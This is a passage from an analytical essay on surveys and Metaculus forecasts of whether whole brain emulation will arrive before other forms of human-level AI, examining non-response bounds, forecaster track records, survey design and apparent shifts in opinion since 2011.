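Neither extreme is believable. A quarter of those who answered chose emulation, and for either limit to hold, everyone who didn't answer would have to agree on the matter. People fail to hand in a form for many reasons that have nothing to do with brains, such as leaving early or disliking polls. But much smaller differences would still change the result:

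| Of the 53, number who would have chosen emulation | Share of all 85 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 7 (13%) | 18% |
| 13 (25%) | 25% |
| 20 (38%) | 33% |
| 27 (51%) | 41% |
| 53 | 72% |

If 38% of the 53 people who did not answer favoured emulation, compared with 25% of those who did, a third of the whole conference would have favoured it. A gap of that size could easily arise if, for example, one of the visiting groups had left before the forms were handed out. A majority of the conference would have favoured emulation only if at least 35 of the 53 did, which is hard to believe.

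This uncertainty is separate from the sampling error behind the earlier confidence interval of 13% to 42%, and a larger poll would not reduce it. If Sandberg and Bostrom had invited 8,500 people and received 3,200 answers on the route, 800 of them for emulation, the confidence interval would have shrunk to about 23.5% to 26.5%. The limits for everyone invited would still have been 9% and 72%, because the distance between them is the share of invited people whose answers are unknown.

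The same method gives a range of about 30% to 65% for the AGI group in 2012–2013, and 0% to 71% for the TOP100 group. These ranges overlap, so missing replies could in principle explain the gap between the groups. But none of the 29 TOP100 respondents marked emulation, and 46 of the 71 non-respondents would have had to mark it for the group to match the AGI respondents' 46%.

### Metaculus forecasters and their record

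Metaculus has no such limits because it has no invitation list. Its forecasters choose to join the site and then choose which questions to answer. Someone who answers a question about brain emulation may be a neuroscientist, a reader of Hanson's book or a person working through every AI question.

Unlike the conference surveys, Metaculus has a record of scored forecasts. Three Metaculus staff members reviewed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, with forecasts from 2,052 users. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.207. A version that gave more weight to users with good records and made the combined forecast more extreme scored 0.182.

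An earlier analysis scored the community at 0.237 and called this close to chance, but it used only a small subset of the questions. On 88 questions with numerical answers, such as dates, the community did clearly better, scoring 0.096 on a comparable scale, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible range would have scored 0.172.

The staff were evaluating their own company's work, as a commenter pointed out. They cautioned that a good record on AI questions in general does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

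The record is of very limited use for question 372 because it covers questions that resolved within a few years and provides little evidence about forecasts near 1%. If all 64 questions had concerned events with a true probability of 1%, there would have been a 53% chance that none happened. With a true probability of 3%, that chance would still have been 14%. Even 64 Noes out of 64 would therefore not have shown which probability was right.

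### Do experts forecast AI better?

Older evidence is discouraging about experts' ability to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published predictions, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Both groups often predicted that it was 16 to 25 years away, in 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the non-experts'. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found this unsurprising, because people learn to make good judgements from quick feedback, and nobody has had any feedback on human-level AI.

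Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates people gave, not how accurate those dates were. They acknowledge that two groups can have the same spread of dates while one contains better forecasters. The similarity between the experts' and non-experts' dates still suggests that both groups may reach them by similar guesswork.

A 2022 tournament allows a more direct test. It included 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change, but the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate.

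On AI, specialists did better:

| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
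| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

There were only four questions, and progress on all of them was faster than either group expected, so anyone inclined to optimism about technology would have done well. The climate questions in the same tournament suggest that such optimism may be part of the explanation. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists were also less accurate than superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

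Brain emulation needs a great deal of physical equipment, so it is more like carbon capture than a mathematics benchmark. If forecasters tend to underrate progress in software and overrate progress in equipment, they will overestimate the chance that emulation comes first. But the evidence for this tendency comes from a handful of questions, none of them about brains.

More recent panels have not filled the gap. *Wave 2* (2025) reports a round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, with 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. Neuroscientists were not a separate group. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts about AI. This suggests that the mix of fields matters little for general questions about AI progress, but the finding does not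 carry over to emulation, on which groups within AI differed enormously in 2012–2013.

### A sample that could answer the question

A better survey would draw people at random from separate lists: recent authors in machine learning, recent authors in brain mapping and computational neuroscience, and forecasters with a scored record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is a model for the first list because its organisers invited people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. Nobody can join such a list just by being enthusiastic about AGI. The survey should report each list's results separately, because there is no correct ratio of neuroscientists to computer scientists.

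A good list isn't enough if few people on it reply. AI Impacts gives that survey's response rate as 15%. On a route question, the share of all invitees who favor a given route could then lie anywhere in a range 85 points wide, because the views of those who didn't reply are unknown. It would be better to invite 300 people from each list, pay them for their time and follow up until 240 had answered. That range would then be 20 points wide, and sampling error would be about 6 points either way. The invitation should mention neither emulation nor superintelligence.

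Respondents would divide 100% among the three routes, with a rule for cases such as the averaged cortex. They could then read one another's reasons anonymously and answer again, as in the Delphi method. This would let neuroscientists learn about AI, and AI researchers learn about scanning, before the second estimate. The organisers should also publish the first answers, since the later ones would no longer be independent.

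It would also help to include questions that resolve within a few years, such as whether a laboratory will have mapped a whole mouse brain by a given date. The answers would show who forecasts scanning well and who forecasts AI well, but might not show whose view of the distant future to trust, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

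The easiest way to do much of this would be to extend an existing panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their minds. Adding sixty neuroscientists would create a group about as large as LEAP's group of economists, and asking about the technical route would take one more question.

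## Whether the share given to emulation fell

Emulation received 25% in 2011, 29% in 2012–2013, and between 1.3% and 2% on Metaculus in 2024 and 2025. The drop may not reflect a loss of support, because almost everything else about the question changed along with the date.

| | Oxford poll, 2011 | Four-group survey, 2012–2013 | Metaculus, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure for emulation | 25% | 29% | 1.3% to 2% |
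| What it measures | Share who thought it the most likely of three routes | Share who thought it might be among the main contributors | Median probability that it comes first |
| Who answered | 32 people at one conference | 169 responses from four groups | About 430 self-selected forecasters |
| "Human-level" | Can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Can do most professions as well as a typical human | Matches "most or all core" human cognitive capabilities |
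| Time limit | None | None | 2060 |

### What changed between each pair

The rise from 25% to 29% does not show that support for emulation grew, because the Oxford form allowed one choice and the later form allowed any number. Anyone who thought emulation the most likely route would presumably also have marked it as a possible contributor, so at most 29% of the 2012–2013 respondents would have circled it on the Oxford form. The share would probably have been far lower, since respondents marked nearly five options each on average. The later definition of human-level AI was also easier for engineered systems to meet.

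The 2012–2013 survey and the Metaculus forecast differ in every row of the table. The same person could mark emulation as a contributor and give it a 1.3% chance of coming first, so the figure could fall from 29% to 1.3% without anyone changing their mind. The 2060 limit also excludes futures in which emulation comes first, but after that year.

The Oxford poll and Metaculus are the most comparable pair because both concern which route comes first. But the Oxford figure is a share of votes, while the Metaculus figure is a median probability, so the typical Oxford respondent may already have given emulation a 1% chance.

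The averages are more informative. The Oxford votes imply an average probability of at least 8.3%. Suppose the lower three quarters of the Metaculus forecasts in December 2024 averaged 0.8%, 1.2% and 2%, as in the earlier example. For the overall average to reach 8.3%, the top quarter would have to average x, where

(0.8 + 1.2 + 2 + x) / 4 = 8.3

which makes x about 29%. That is hard to believe, so the Metaculus forecasters probably do give emulation a lower average probability than the Oxford respondents did. But the difference could come from the people, the definitions or the fourteen years in between.

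### Two readings of the fall

One reading is that informed people moved away from emulation as machine learning advanced. In January 2011, no engineered system could write a working program from a description in ordinary English, and the human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, so copying it was an obvious plan. Language models have since learned to do much cognitive work, while researchers are still struggling to emulate a worm's brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilised worm, and less than a third when it can move freely. These developments probably changed some forecasts.

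Alternatively, most of the apparent fall may come from different questions and different respondents. The best evidence is the survey of 2012–2013, in which 46% of the AGI group marked emulation and none of the 29 TOP100 authors did. The two groups answered the same question within about a year of each other, yet the gap between them is almost twice the 24 points that separate the Oxford poll from Metaculus. If the TOP100 authors had been the respondents to the Oxford poll, emulation might well have received no votes, and its share would not appear to have fallen.

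Both readings could be partly right. To separate them, one needs evidence in which the question, the people, or both stayed the same.

### The Metaculus question over time

Metaculus asked its question partly to track how the relative probabilities of emulations and other kinds of AI change over time. The community prediction was 5% in an undated reading, probably from 2021, then 1.5% in December 2024 and 1.3% in October 2025. All three readings come after the 2018 edit, so the question's wording was the same for each.

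The odds against emulation coming first lengthened fourfold, from 19 to 1 to about 76 to 1. This is the best evidence that opinion moved. But the share fell by only 3.7 percentage points, far less than the 24 that a naive comparison with 2011 suggests.

The 5% reading is based on 408 forecasts, which may include several from the same person, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from people revising their answers and how much from new forecasters. Some forecasters may also have lowered their figure because they now expect Metaculus to accept a language model as human-level. The readings begin a decade after the Oxford poll, so they would not show any larger fall before 2021.

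Barnett's question about deep learning moved much further over roughly the same period, from 60% to 95%. In 2021, then, forecasters left about 40% for everything other than deep learning, and by late 2024 they left about 5%. If every alternative had shrunk in proportion, emulation would have gone from 5% to

5% × (5 / 40) ≈ 0.6%

The share given to emulation fell only to 1.3%. This comparison is rough, because medians from different groups of forecasters need not add up, but it suggests that forecasters became more confident in deep learning without becoming less confident in emulation relative to the other alternatives.

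A second Metaculus question, *Will mind uploading happen before AGI?*, stood at 1% with 88 forecasters in October 2025. Many of them probably answered both questions, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

### People who say they changed their minds

The clearest test would be to ask the same people the same question twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this for other questions about AI, comparing the answers 49 researchers gave in two surveys three years apart. It was apparently the first study to ask the same respondents again for forecasts of AI progress. No survey of routes seems to have done this, so the remaining evidence is what individuals have said.

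One of them, Eth, almost certainly commented on Harlan Stewart's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small market on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. Replies address the commenter as DanielEth, and he linked to two of his own papers on emulation, one in *Informatica*, the journal that published Eth's 2017 paper. He wrote that he "used to be a lot more optimistic" about emulation arriving before AGI, and now put its chance of coming first at around 3%. The comment is undated, and he gave no earlier figure.

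Eth's reasons are mostly about the difficulty of emulation. Neurons probably affect one another through many "side channels" that a working model would have to include, because evolution did not design them as components with tidy inputs and outputs. Like Bostrom, he expected others to use the same knowledge to build brain-inspired AI first. This is a change of informed opinion, as the first reading predicts, but he did not attribute it to advances in machine learning.

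The speed of AI does affect his figure, though. Of his 3%, only about 1 point falls before 2053. The other 2 points belong to futures in which neither technology exists by then, and he gave those futures a chance of about 40%. Suppose he came to think they were only 10% likely. If nothing else changed, the 2 points would shrink to

2% × (10 / 40) = 0.5%

and his total would drop to 1.5%, the same as the Metaculus forecast of December 2024. He would not need to think any worse of emulation itself.

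Schons changed his mind in the other direction, though about whether emulation is achievable, not whether it will come first. In 2023 he found the idea absurd. The Wellcome Trust had just estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. After a year of research and a 175-page report, Schons thinks that about five years and $100 million might be enough. He credits software that corrects the tracing, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. He now finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

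The same research raised his estimate of the technology. But he is now less certain that emulation can make advanced AI safer, as he had hoped, because AI is developing so fast.

Robin Hanson appears not to have changed his mind. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he still believed in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. A very expensive AGI could come before emulation without proving him wrong. He also expects AGI to take a long time, perhaps more than a century, and guesses that emulation will be available within a century. Someone who shared his view of emulation but expected AGI in the 2030s could reach the opposite conclusion about the order.

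Three people are far too few to measure a trend, and people who have changed their minds are more likely to write about it than people who haven't.

### Less likely to be first, or less likely at all

Emulation can become less likely to arrive first without becoming any harder to achieve. The earlier worked example shows how strong this effect is. It used a median date of about 2073 for emulation and treated the two arrival dates as independent. In the first four rows below, only the date of general AI changes.

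| Median for general AI | Median for emulation | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2073 | 39% |
| 2050 | 2073 | 28% |
| 2040 | 2073 | 15% |
| 2032 | 2073 | 3.6% |
| 2032 | 2062 | 5.7% |

Moving the median forecast for general AI from 2060 to 2032 lowers emulation's chance of coming first from 39% to 3.6%, even though the forecast for emulation itself doesn't change in this example. In the last row, the forecast for emulation is also about ten years earlier, but its chance of coming first is still only a fifth of what it was when general AI had a median of 2050.

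Forecasts about feasibility are much higher than 1%. On Manifold, *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* stood at 80%, although the market is small and requires more than 75% of philosophers of mind to agree that the person survived the process. On Metaculus, 173 forecasters gave a median of 2073 and a range of 2042 to 2207 for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). If that range covers the middle half of the combined forecast, as is usual on the site, the forecast implies about a one-in-four chance of emulation before 2042.

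This range is much wider than the one in the worked example. Substituting it would raise emulation's chance of coming first from 3.6% to about 15%. The published 1.3% therefore makes sense only if forecasters expect nearly all early emulations to follow human-level AI, perhaps because the AI would do much of the work of developing them.

Another forecast fits this explanation less well. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* had a community prediction of 1.5%. If general AI arrives in 2032, most of the one-in-four chance must fall between 2037 and 2042. The questions probably attracted different people who never compared their answers, though forecasters may really expect such a delay. Only 49 people answered the question about the five years after AGI, and their predictions ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

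None of these feasibility forecasts has a dated earlier version to compare it with, so they can't show whether people in general now consider emulation more achievable than they did in 2011, as Schons does, or less achievable, as Eth does.

### Old answers with a new date

Comparisons across years are also easy to get wrong because a document may be dated later than its data. Müller and Bostrom's 2016 paper contains answers from 2012 and 2013. It appeared on arXiv, a repository of research papers, in August 2025, and at least one automated summary has since presented it as a new study.

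The abstract gives the years of the questionnaire, but it also describes the aim as finding out what the best experts "currently" think, and a reader or program that trusts the upload date will take this to mean 2025. The 29% for emulation then looks recent, so support appears to have risen slightly since 2011, and experts appear to disagree greatly with the Metaculus forecasters of 2025. The survey's median date of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI also looks like current expert opinion, though the respondents gave it about ten years before ChatGPT came out.

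Metaculus pages show the latest forecast next to the date the question opened, so a careless reader could mistake the 1.3% forecast from October 2025 for one made in November 2016.
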